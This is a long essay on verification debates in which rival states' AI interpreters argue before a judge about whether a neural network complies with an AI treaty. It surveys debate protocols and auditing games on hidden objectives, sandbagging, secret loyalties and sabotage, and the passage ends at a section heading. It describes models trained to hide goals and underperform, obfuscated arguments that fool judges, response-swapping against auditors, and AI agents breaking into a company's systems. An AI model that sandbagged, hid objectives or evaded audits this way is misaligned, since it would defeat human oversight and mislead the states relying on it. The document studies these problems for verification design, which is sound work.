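# Burden of proof and default verdicts when AI verification debates end unresolved

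## The debate, the parties and the rules for an unresolved case

An AI verification debate is a proposed way for two rival states to check whether each is keeping an agreement about artificial intelligence. The agreement might limit the objectives or capabilities of a state's AI systems. To check compliance, one state (the inspected state) lets its rival (the inspecting state) examine a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI. The inspecting state may allege a violation. Each state sets its own AI system, called an interpreter, to work on the network. The two interpreters then argue before a judge about what they found, each for its own state. The judge can be a person, a panel or a computer system that both states trust.

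No two states have ever run such a debate. Anyone designing one has to borrow from the theory of debate between AI systems, experiments in which auditors search a model for a planted flaw, the economics of proof, international courts and the record of arms control, none of which fits exactly.

A debate may end with the judge unable to say who is right. Even then, the network must either run or stay off, and sanctions must either follow or not. If the states have not agreed beforehand what happens in this case, they will argue about it when each already knows which answer suits it.

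### Why reading the weights is not enough

A neural network is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. To produce an output, a computer turns the input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, multiplying and adding them using the weights at each layer. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction improves the network's score on its training examples. The finished file works, but it contains no explicit statement of a goal.

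An inspector counting missiles knows what a missile is, but learns nothing about what a network is for by finding that a weight in its fortieth layer equals 0.0173. Reading all the weights in a trillion-weight network at one per second would take about 31,700 years, and the inspector still would not know the network's purpose.

Researchers can do better by recording which internal units become active on which inputs, looking for patterns that go with a recognisable concept, and then strengthening or suppressing a pattern to see whether the network's behaviour changes. But one unit usually takes part in many patterns and one pattern usually spreads over many units, so any label on a pattern is a hypothesis. The evidence that a pattern responds to text about power stations may be quite solid, but concluding that it serves a plan to shut them down is a much bigger step.

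Observing the network's behavior is not enough either. Two networks can give the same answers on every test an inspector thinks of and still differ on an untested input. A developer could even train a network to behave well until a particular signal appears. Capabilities are a little easier to verify, because success at a forbidden task proves that the network has the ability. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the inspector may have asked badly or the developer may have trained the network to underperform.

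Arms control negotiators have faced milder versions of both problems. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on who should judge compliance with arms treaties, Edward Ifft writes that judging a state's intentions is a level harder than gathering and interpreting data. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions and has not entered into force, avoids the need to judge intentions by forbidding only the explosion. Even clear signs of preparation don't entitle another state to request an on-site inspection. An agreement on AI objectives can't avoid the problem this way, because it forbids the objective itself.

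Ifft also warns against using the word "capability" loosely. Any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the capability to make biological weapons, so nobody can tell from that alone whether it has broken a rule. A clause against "dangerous cyber capabilities" would have the same problem with almost any strong general-purpose model, unless the drafters specified the task, the test and the score.

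### Two interpreters and a judge

Human analysts cannot work through a large network alone, so each state would use AI to interpret it. Letting either state supply the only interpreter would be risky, because the inspected state could build one that overlooks the violation and the inspecting state could build one that always finds something. A neutral interpreter may be hard to find if the two states are the United States and China, which *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes as the countries building the world's most advanced AI systems.

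Great powers already behave this way with other kinds of evidence. The test ban treaty's monitoring system, designed to have 337 facilities worldwide, collects seismic, radionuclide and other sensor data. Ifft notes that the United States can process all the raw data and do its own analysis, while states without that capacity can ask the treaty's data centre in Vienna for help. Two AI rivals would presumably each want the same capacity as the United States. Each would still have to satisfy itself that its own interpreter was reliable, which would be hard.

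Debate is a way to make use of two partisan experts. It comes from research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The judge cannot examine the whole network but may be able to settle one small disputed point, and each side has an incentive to steer the judge toward the point where the other side is wrong.

In an imaginary agreement, two states promise not to train networks to attack each other's electricity grids. The inspected state's interpreter opens by claiming that the network has no such objective. It gives its grounds, which might cover the training data, the internal patterns that respond to grid-related input and the network's behaviour in simulated control rooms. The inspecting state's interpreter then challenges one of those grounds. It points to a pattern that becomes active when the input mentions control systems on the inspecting state's territory,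 and contends that this pattern sets off sabotage. The first interpreter replies that the pattern comes from ordinary engineering manuals, and that suppressing it changes only the network's vocabulary.

The challenger can then attack that reply. With luck, each round narrows the dispute until the judge can check what remains, perhaps by asking technicians to run a single experiment. The judge then decides. The inspecting state could also go first, by making an accusation.

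The dispute may never narrow that far, for instance because one side relies on an obfuscated argument, a chain of reasoning with a flaw that the other side cannot locate. The judge then still doesn't know which side is right after hearing the whole debate.

All of this is still a proposal, and current diplomacy is far from adopting it. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent also said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed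 to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Private researchers have drafted AI treaties, but no government has signed one, and Sheehan judged in July that mutually binding, enforceable agreements were "probably not possible right now".

### Monitoring and verification

A judge's finding would not end the matter even if the judge were certain. Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. Ifft describes monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as a judgment, made at the political level, on whether a party is meeting that obligation.

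The bilateral nuclear treaties Ifft discusses strictly separated inspection from judgments on compliance. An inspection team could record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", and the other party to the treaty made the judgment. Ifft gives two reasons for this restriction. It makes work in the field less confrontational, and judging compliance may require information from sources that inspectors, at one place and on one day, do not have. The two sides could discuss problems in joint commissions, which met in secret. The commission for START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements.

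In a debate over a neural network, the interpreters' recordings and experiments are monitoring. The judge's finding is harder to classify because it goes further than an inspector's note of an ambiguity but falls short of verification in Ifft's sense. The judge weighs the data and reaches a conclusion under rules that both states accepted, but each government would then consider that finding alongside its own intelligence before deciding what to do. Much of that intelligence would never reach the judge, because governments protect their sources and methods. Ifft thinks they neither can nor should share everything. As a compromise, he suggests that a government point inspectors toward a suspicious site without revealing how it knew, and accept that the tip will carry less weight without an explanation. An inspecting state could similarly direct its interpreter to a particular kind of input.

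There is a case for a judge who belongs to neither state. Ifft argues that, after the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, most of the world gives more credence to respected international bodies than to any single country. But he adds that an international body may know enough to declare a state in noncompliance and still have good reason to hesitate before certifying compliance, because nobody can prove a negative. The inspectors may have gone to the wrong site or interviewed the wrong people. Ifft considers this principle valid, but warns that taking it to extremes guarantees that compliance issues never get resolved. It is easy to reach that extreme with a neural network, because the untested inputs will always vastly outnumber the tested ones.

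Ifft also gives an example of what can happen when a question stays open. In 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, reported North Korea to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The board cited both noncompliance and the agency's inability to verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Neither UN body had acted when Ifft wrote. The inability to verify neither cleared North Korea nor established a violation, and states that expect similar findings about neural networks would do well to decide in advance what follows from one.

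### Four rules to fix beforehand

"Burden of proof" covers more than one thing, so in a verification debate it helps to split it up and to fix four rules before anyone inspects the network.

The burden of production is the duty to provide evidence or access, such as the weights, the training records, or time on a computer that can run the network. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the judge remains undecided. The standard of proof is how sure the judge must be before making a finding. The default verdict is the finding that applies automatically when a debate is unresolved, meaning nobody has shown either compliance or violation to the agreed standard.

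In the earlier example of the network and the electricity grid, the judge might hear both interpreters and put the chance of a violation at 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of compliance. If the agreement requires 90 per cent confidence for a finding either way, the debate is unresolved because both figures fall short.

Now lower the standard to "more likely than not" and leave everything else alone. The judge finds a violation on exactly the same evidence. In general, if *s* is the confidence that either finding requires, the debate stays unresolved whenever the judge's probability of a violation lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. At 90 per cent that is everything between 10 and 90. At 75 per cent it is everything between 25 and 75, and at "more likely than not" only a dead heat remains. (The states could also set one standard for finding a violation and another for clearing a network.)

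With the standard back at 90 per cent and the judge's opinion at 60 per cent, whichever state carries the burden of persuasion fails. The inspecting state does not get the finding of violation it wanted if it carries the burden, and the inspected state does not get its clearance if the burden moves to it.

When only two verdicts are available, the burden of proof almost entirely determines the default verdict. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden, so a court in doubt acquits. With a third possible verdict, knowing which party loses no longer settles the result. Suppose the inspected state fails to meet its burden. The agreement could record a violation, with sanctions to follow, or it could record only that the network remains uncleared and must stay off until a second inspection. The inspected state loses either way, but most governments would fight much harder against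 the first version.

The remaining burden is production, the duty to supply evidence, which a state can have without having to prove its case. Suppose the judge is stuck at 60 per cent largely because the training records are missing, and only the inspected state has them. If the agreement required that state to hand them over, it has broken a rule, whatever the truth about its network, even if the inspecting state still has to persuade the judge. If the agreement didn't require this, the missing records are only a gap in the inspecting state's case.

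### Two truths and three outcomes

The network either complies with the agreement or violates it, and the debate can end in any of three ways. That makes six combinations.

| The truth | Cleared | Violation found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network complies | Correct | False accusation | False accusation, if the default treats the state as a violator |
| The network violates | Missed violation | Correct | Missed violation, if the default treats the state as compliant |

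Verification can fail by treating a violating state as compliant (a missed violation) or a compliant state as a violator (a false accusation). Arms control has overcorrected in both directions. Ifft recalls that during the Cold War, overzealous enforcers were quick to take earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. By the time he was writing, he thought the problem had reversed and governments were reluctant to face inconvenient compliance issues.

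A missed violation lets one state keep running a system that the other believes it has ruled out. A false accusation punishes a state that complied, and may persuade it that complying is pointless.

The default verdict matters in the right-hand column. Suppose that 30 of 100 debates end unresolved, and that 24 of those 30 concern compliant networks and 6 concern violating ones. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones.) The states would miss 6 violations if the default were to clear the network, and would make 24 false accusations if the default were a finding of violation. A default that withholds clearance without alleging a breach formally avoids both errors, but it keeps 24 compliant networks idle to stop 6 violating ones.

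The number of unresolved debates would also not stay at 30 if the default changed, because a state that benefits from an unresolved debate has a reason to cause one.

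## Why a debate over a neural network can end without an answer

A debate can end unresolved even when both states sincerely want an answer, because interpreters miss things and judges lose track of the argument. It can also end that way because one state worked to keep the judge confused. Anyone choosing a default verdict needs to know how each kind of case arises and whether the judge could tell them apart. If the judge can't, a default that punishes deliberate confusion will also punish honest states.

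### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests in which human debaters argued over physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or changed what an ambiguous word meant halfway through, and the researchers rewrote the rules to stop them. None of the rule changes stopped a dishonest debater from building a long argument for a false answer in which almost every step was true. In such cases, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, the honest debater knew that the answer was false but could not find the bad step.

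Their simplest illustration, slightly modified here, involves a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater runs a quick mathematical test, which shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and reports the result. The dishonest debater insists that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no prime factor of the number, which is false for exactly one range.

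The honest debater also knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false, but can't say which one without searching for the factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a number this large. Even if the judge can check 50 ranges chosen at random, the chance of hitting the false claim is only 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent of the time, every claim the judge checks is true.

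Meanwhile, the dishonest debater makes the same complaint about the honest side's proof that the quick test works. The dishonest debater says the proof must contain a mistake, but that it's impossible to say where. The judge checks some steps of that proof and finds them all true as well.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof would be fairly easy to find and factors would not, so only the failure to find a mistake is much evidence. Other false arguments have no such difference to point out. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater can pick a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, then claim both that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. One of these claims must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater then splits each claim again in a similar way. After *n* rounds there are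 2ⁿ claims and only one is false, so a claim picked at random is false with probability 1/2ⁿ. Ten rounds give 1,024 claims, and twenty give more than a million.

As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could do something like this for every physics question they had been studying, including puzzles about icebergs and a ball on a string. The experiments show that people can construct such arguments, but the researchers don't report how often judges fell for them, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

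Honest arguments gave judges trouble too. Two honest arguments each ran to about 30 steps when the researchers had written out less than half of them. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single step, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. The UK AI Security Institute says the underlying problem is that the dishonest side's strategy takes little effort, while the honest side has to solve something much harder. A newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, is meant to correct that imbalance.

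The honest side may be at a further disadvantage when the debate is about a neural network. Suppose the inspecting state's interpreter has examined thousands of networks and recognises a sabotage objective from patterns it learned in those cases. It may be right, but Barnes and Christiano expect debate to work poorly for that kind of knowledge because it doesn't break down into steps that a judge can check. The inspected state's interpreter replies with 5,000 claims about what the parts of the network do, nearly all of them true.

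Now suppose the network complies. The inspected state's interpreter makes 5,000 claims, all true this time, and the inspecting state's interpreter maintains that there is an error somewhere among them. The judge hears almost the same debate. In the first case the inspected state is deliberately obfuscating, and in the second the inspecting state is deliberately obstructing, but the transcript alone doesn't show which is happening. Even a very long argument doesn't prove bad faith, because an honest interpreter may have no shorter one.

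### Auditors often miss what they are looking for

A debate can also fail because neither interpreter has found the decisive evidence. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it without being told what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit quirks in the program that scored its answers during training and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while a team with the weights and training data succeeded.

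Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model from openly available parts in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Two questioning techniques that had exposed the original in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples now almost never worked. The researchers found an internal pattern that became active when the model exploited the quirks, but they didn't run a second game, so they couldn't say whether auditors would have understood what it meant.

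*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, led from the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were benign, but the team had given some of them odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

The auditors first had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. They then had 80 more hours and could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct worked answer tends to restore the ability it was hiding. The table gives the auditors' stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

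| Model | The truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

At a 90 per cent standard of proof, the auditors would have made three false accusations in the first phase and two in the second. They were initially confident that Cedar was the only model fit to release. They were also 95 per cent sure that Yew was sandbagging, even though it was a small public model with inert padding and they had an unpadded copy as a trusted reference.

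The auditors exposed Cedar by training it, but they did not have time to train Oak on the task where it was hiding something, and they became less suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time the auditors would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew. The experiment shows that time can matter as much as permission to train the models, but with one team of auditors and ten models in all, counting an easier trial game, it is too small to give a reliable error rate.

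Auditors do much better when a model hasn't been trained to hide its sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the AI company Anthropic, but not to conceal it. A human auditor, helped by an AI auditor, correctly distinguished these three from two benign models within two hours.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that audits using only inputs and outputs were more successful on models that more readily stated their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. A state hiding a violation would presumably train its network not to disclose it, so good results on models that state their biases should offer little reassurance.

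In the largest test so far, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58 per cent with the best extra tool. That tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and didn't look inside the model.

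Tools that read or altered the models' internals helped on some models and hurt on others. With one tool that altered the internals to make a model more honest, success fell to 22.3 per cent, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The hardest models to audit had learned it from example conversations and then received the toughest training against disclosure. On these models, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool succeeded 82.6 per cent of the time on models that had the same training against disclosure but had learned their behaviour from documents describing it.

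Under a verification agreement, the interpreters would at least know what to look for. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much that helps. Their models secretly favoured one politician in narrow circumstances. Auditors using five standard questioning techniques found nothing until they knew which politician it was. Once they knew, each technique's detection rate on each model was between 0 and 17 per cent.

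When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, it brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the main models. But one model without this training gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations, so an auditor who counted those answers would have wrongly accused it. Having an AI monitor read the training data worked better than questioning the models, and the monitor could pick out planted examples even when they were rare. An inspecting state may therefore learn more from the training records than from extra time with the finished network.

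The most systematic study of access is *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They varied how much of a model's internals a detector could see, how many examples the detector had and how large it was. In one experiment, the detector had to pick out lies told by four language models. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means it perfectly separated lies from honest answers.

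Detectors scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the network's internals. They scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 transcripts. Access to further layers added very little. These results might encourage a state that wants to offer partial access, but when detectors trained on one kind of lie were tested on another, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and more training examples tended to make the drop worse.

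In another experiment, a developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Detectors given only the model's final yes-or-no prediction could do no better than guessing, however much data they had. An inspected state that ran the network itself could do the same as the developer. But access to the model's internals rarely helped when the auditor only wanted to compare its average predictions for two groups of people. How much access an inspecting state needs therefore depends on what the agreement forbids.

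Goyal and colleagues trained their lie detectors on examples labelled with the right answer, whereas the *AuditBench* investigator had to work out the planted behaviour for itself. An interpreter looking for a hidden objective in a rival's network would be more like the investigator, which benefited less from seeing the internals than the lie detectors did.

None of these games settles how an auditor could show that nothing is left to find. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raises this question and notes that people can't repeat a game once they know the answer, which is one reason for using AI auditors. In cryptographic theory, a developer could, under certain assumptions, hide some behaviours from any practical inspection. So when two capable interpreters find nothing conclusive, the network may be clean, or a violation may be well hidden, quite possibly on purpose.

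### Access that exposes secrets

Even if more access often helps, states won't grant full access, because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see weaknesses that their government could exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley (2026) gives this explanation in *Proving the Negative*, drawing on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use the problem to explain why arms control is so rare.

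The conflict between verification and secrecy is old. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided assurance, but each was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about other things. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

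How bad the problem gets depends on the technology. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large and fixed, and other states can observe them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

A general-purpose neural network is more like the fermenter. Daley writes mostly about monitoring large training runs rather than inspecting finished networks, but even there he expects a monitor to learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and which facilities do national security work. Inspecting the weights would be riskier still, because anyone who copies them has the network. Goyal and colleagues note that even without the weights, people have used ordinary query access to extract a model's training data and to train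 imitations of it.

Better analysis may not ease the problem, because a state has to consider what its rival could learn from the data today and what a future AI system could learn from the same stored data. Daley describes a loop in which the inspected state fears exposure and restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which needs more access. He proposes monitoring that separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected. He cites work that reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but says nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state.

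Investigators' access can be narrow even when no rival government is involved. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Two rival states would presumably start with less trust in each other than OpenAI and the researchers had.

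Goyal and colleagues hope that auditors and developers can bargain, for example by allowing more queries when a developer won't show a model's internals. In their lie-detection results, however, more transcripts did not on average fully make up for the missing internals, which limits such bargains. Whatever the bargain, a compliant state protecting its secrets can refuse a request in the same words as a state that is hiding a violation and perhaps protecting secrets too.

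### Judges and their errors

Even good evidence has to convince the judge. Of the experiments discussed here, only Barnes and Christiano's had judges hear two sides argue. The newer ones tested a lone auditor or an AI grader, so they show how people and AI systems reach verdicts about models but not how a debate would change those verdicts.

An AI judge may be biased towards a guilty verdict. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an auditor that read a transcript and either described the model's hidden quirk or concluded that there was none. When the model had no planted quirk and its instructions forbade it to deny having goals, the auditor cleared it in only 8 per cent of cases. The auditor usually reported a vague aim of keeping users engaged. Under two other sets of instructions, it still falsely accused the model about half the time, clearing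 it in 49 and 53 per cent of cases.

A judge can't safely rely on the network's own answers, because these can be false too. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. One model wrongly answered yes to 3 of them and a smaller model to 6, while three others made no such mistakes. A judge who took a yes as a confession would have condemned some innocent models and could not have identified them from the answers alone.

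Lamerton and Roger checked an AI grader against human labels on 50 conversations. The grader matched the labels on 90 per cent, and in all five disagreements it flagged disloyal behaviour where the human did not. The sample is small, but here too the errors were false accusations.

A judge who sees only an interpreter's summary could also miss a violation recorded in the underlying evidence. In the sabotage game of Treutlein and colleagues, the AI auditor working alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning behaviour in individual conversations with the other two, but its overall report on each model, which combined about 2,100 conversations, omitted those findings. The human auditor caught both saboteurs by reading the most suspicious conversations directly.

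In the sandbagging game, the auditors had a measurement of Cedar's internals that correctly indicated deception across many tasks, but they didn't trust it enough to rely on it. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably also exaggerated their confidence, because to win they had to assign at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging to every sandbagging model and no more than 50 per cent to every benign one. If an agreement announced a 90 per cent standard, its interpreters might likewise exaggerate their confidence to meet it.

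In the older debate experiments, many judges Barnes and Christiano hired online were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers began admitting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, because they wanted judges who could reason well but didn't already know the answer. A judge in a verification debate would similarly be able to reason carefully but unable to interpret the network unaided.

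The researchers also found that picking a winner can reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 98 per cent chance of happening. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest one says 99.99. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to what actually happened, the dishonest debater will win 98 times in 100. The researchers switched to a scoring rule that heavily penalises false certainty in the rare cases when it is wrong. This works only if somebody eventually learns the truth, and two states arguing over a hidden objective may never learn it.

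All of this can happen even when the judge and the states act in good faith. But a state that knows the judge's weaknesses can exploit them, for instance by hiding one damning experiment among 2,000 harmless ones.

### What the judge can infer about guilt

An unresolved debate should by itself raise the judge's suspicion only if debates over violating networks end unresolved more often than debates over compliant ones, and nobody has measured either rate. A violating state has a strong reason to obfuscate, but a debate over a compliant state's network may also end unresolved because the state refuses access to protect its secrets, needs thousands of steps to make an honest case, or has a rival that prolongs the doubt on purpose.

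In the sandbagging game, the auditors finished with the same 49 per cent confidence about Oak, which was hiding an ability, and Maple, which wasn't. At a 90 per cent standard, both cases would be unresolved, and a judge who treated that as a sign of guilt would be right about Oak and wrong about Maple. To do better, the judge would need to know why each debate stalled, for example whether a state withheld records it had promised to provide or the interpreters ran out of time.

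## How AI debate protocols decide when neither side finds a flaw

Computer scientists who design debates between AI systems write a protocol, a set of rules that fixes who speaks when, what the judge checks and how the debaters score. The protocol has to specify what the judge does in every case, including when nobody can point to an error. Every protocol therefore contains a default verdict, and two protocols can lead to opposite verdicts on the same inconclusive exchange.

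### A judge with two answers

Debate is related to the interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. In the standard definition, which Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) set out in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, the verifier chooses when to stop and then outputs 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". It cannot output "don't know", so whatever it outputs when the exchange is inconclusive is the default verdict.

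The definition rates a protocol by two kinds of error. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover gets it accepted with probability at least 1 − *a*. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − *b*, whatever the prover does. The errors *a* and *b* must add up to less than 1, which excludes any protocol that only applies a default. A verifier that rejects everything has a soundness error of 0 but a completeness error of 1, and one that accepts everything has the reverse. A verifier that tosses a coin also fails, because both of its errors are one half.

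How these errors affect the two states depends on which one makes the claim. If the inspected state claims that its network complies, poor completeness leaves compliant networks uncleared and poor soundness misses violations. If the inspecting state claims that the network is in violation, poor completeness misses violations and poor soundness produces false accusations. A protocol that is "safe" in the computer scientists' sense, meaning sound, can therefore protect the inspecting state in the first case and the inspected state in the second.

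### Recursive debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. In its recursive form, one debater (the claimant) splits a claim into subclaims and explains how each supports it. The other (the challenger) picks a subclaim to dispute, and the claimant splits that one too. They continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check, and whoever is right about it wins.

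By default, a claim stands unless the challenger locates a flaw in it. A challenger that picks a true subclaim loses, even if the subclaim next to it is false. This default does no harm if both debaters have unlimited computing power, because the challenger then always finds the flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on that assumption when they proved how much a weak judge could learn from a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) works out how few questions a judge needs to ask. It still relies on the same assumption and lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

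Real debaters have limits, so a challenger facing an obfuscated argument can only guess where the flaw is. If the argument wins by default when the challenger misses the flaw, a violating state that hid one false claim among a thousand would win 999 debates in 1,000. The same default would let an inspecting state convict a compliant rival with an accusation whose error nobody could locate.

In 2024 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called doubly-efficient debate. The claimant writes out the entire argument at the start, in steps that a judge could check. An honest debater with ordinary computing power can then always win, but the claimant has to write out even the undisputed parts. If the honest defence of a neural network needs a million steps, the inspected state would have to write them all.

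### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) shifts the burden of finding an error from the opponent to the claimant. The claimant (here the prover) still splits the claim into subclaims, but the opponent (the estimator) only has to say how likely each one is to be true, not which one is false. The prover then has to show that those probabilities are wrong. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. The researchers corrected the paper in July 2026, and the corrected rules follow.

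1. The prover states its claim, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true. A trusted random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. The prover earns a small opening reward if the draw agrees with what it claimed.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
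3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. It gives them jointly, so it can say that exactly one of ten is false without saying which.
4. A random draw from these probabilities produces a set of answers, and a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand works out what they imply for the main claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
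5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the new main claim, and the debaters repeat the process from step 2. At the bottom the judge answers the remaining question directly, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's answer.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a factor ρ at each level, so a lie early in the debate can never gain more than it loses later. With *d* levels of splitting, the opening reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, and the judge's answer at the end has a weight of 1.

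For example, if ρ = 4 and there is one level of splitting, the opening reward is 1/16, the consistency check in step 4 has a weight of 1/4, and the judge's answer has a weight of 1. The inspected state's interpreter is the prover. It correctly claims that the network complies, and it can defend every subclaim.

An honest estimator gives a probability of 100 per cent, and the prover collects 1/16, or 0.0625. A dishonest estimator might say 20 per cent, which lowers the prover's expected opening reward to 0.0125. The prover then answers that 20 per cent is too low. If the estimator gives true probabilities for the subclaims, those probabilities imply that the network complies, which contradicts the 20 per cent. The prover gains a quarter of the 0.8 difference, or 0.2. If the estimator keeps lying, at least one of its subclaim probabilities must be wrong by 0.2 or more, provided the argument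 is stable. The prover picks that subclaim, the judge contradicts the estimator, and the prover again gains at least 0.2. The prover's total is at least 0.2125 in both cases, so the estimator loses at least 0.15 by lying.

Suppose the network violates the agreement. The prover claims that it complies and offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, though neither side knows which. The estimator gives the main claim no chance of being true, so the prover earns no opening reward. It also estimates that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives every subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check. The prover can still pick a subclaim and say that 90 per cent is too low. The judge will find the subclaim true nine times in ten, which gains the prover 0.1, and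 false one time in ten, which loses it 0.9, so on average the prover gains nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness and soundness in general. Completeness means that an honest prover has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power, if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. Soundness means that for any prover strategy, some estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can limit the prover's average payoff to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. Soundness doesn't require the argument to be stable.

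The guarantee is about averages over many questions. The researchers don't prove that the judge can tell who is right on each one, and they describe the payoff as imperfectly correlated with the truth. That is good enough for a company training a model on thousands of questions, but not for two governments that need a verdict on one network.

Researchers disagree about how much the protocol achieves. Beth Barnes, who helped identify the obfuscated arguments problem, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain-language account of the protocol. She admired the technical work but thought the paper's title was misleading. She thought the difficulty was telling large honest arguments from large dishonest ones, not soundness, which a judge can always get by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples.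 Jacob Pfau replied that most people who knew of the problem had probably not realised that it threatened only completeness, and ought to change their minds.

For verification, Barnes's point matters more. When the claim is that a network complies, the protocol reduces missed violations by leaving some compliant networks uncleared. How many it leaves uncleared depends on how many honest arguments are stable.

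### True claims with unstable arguments

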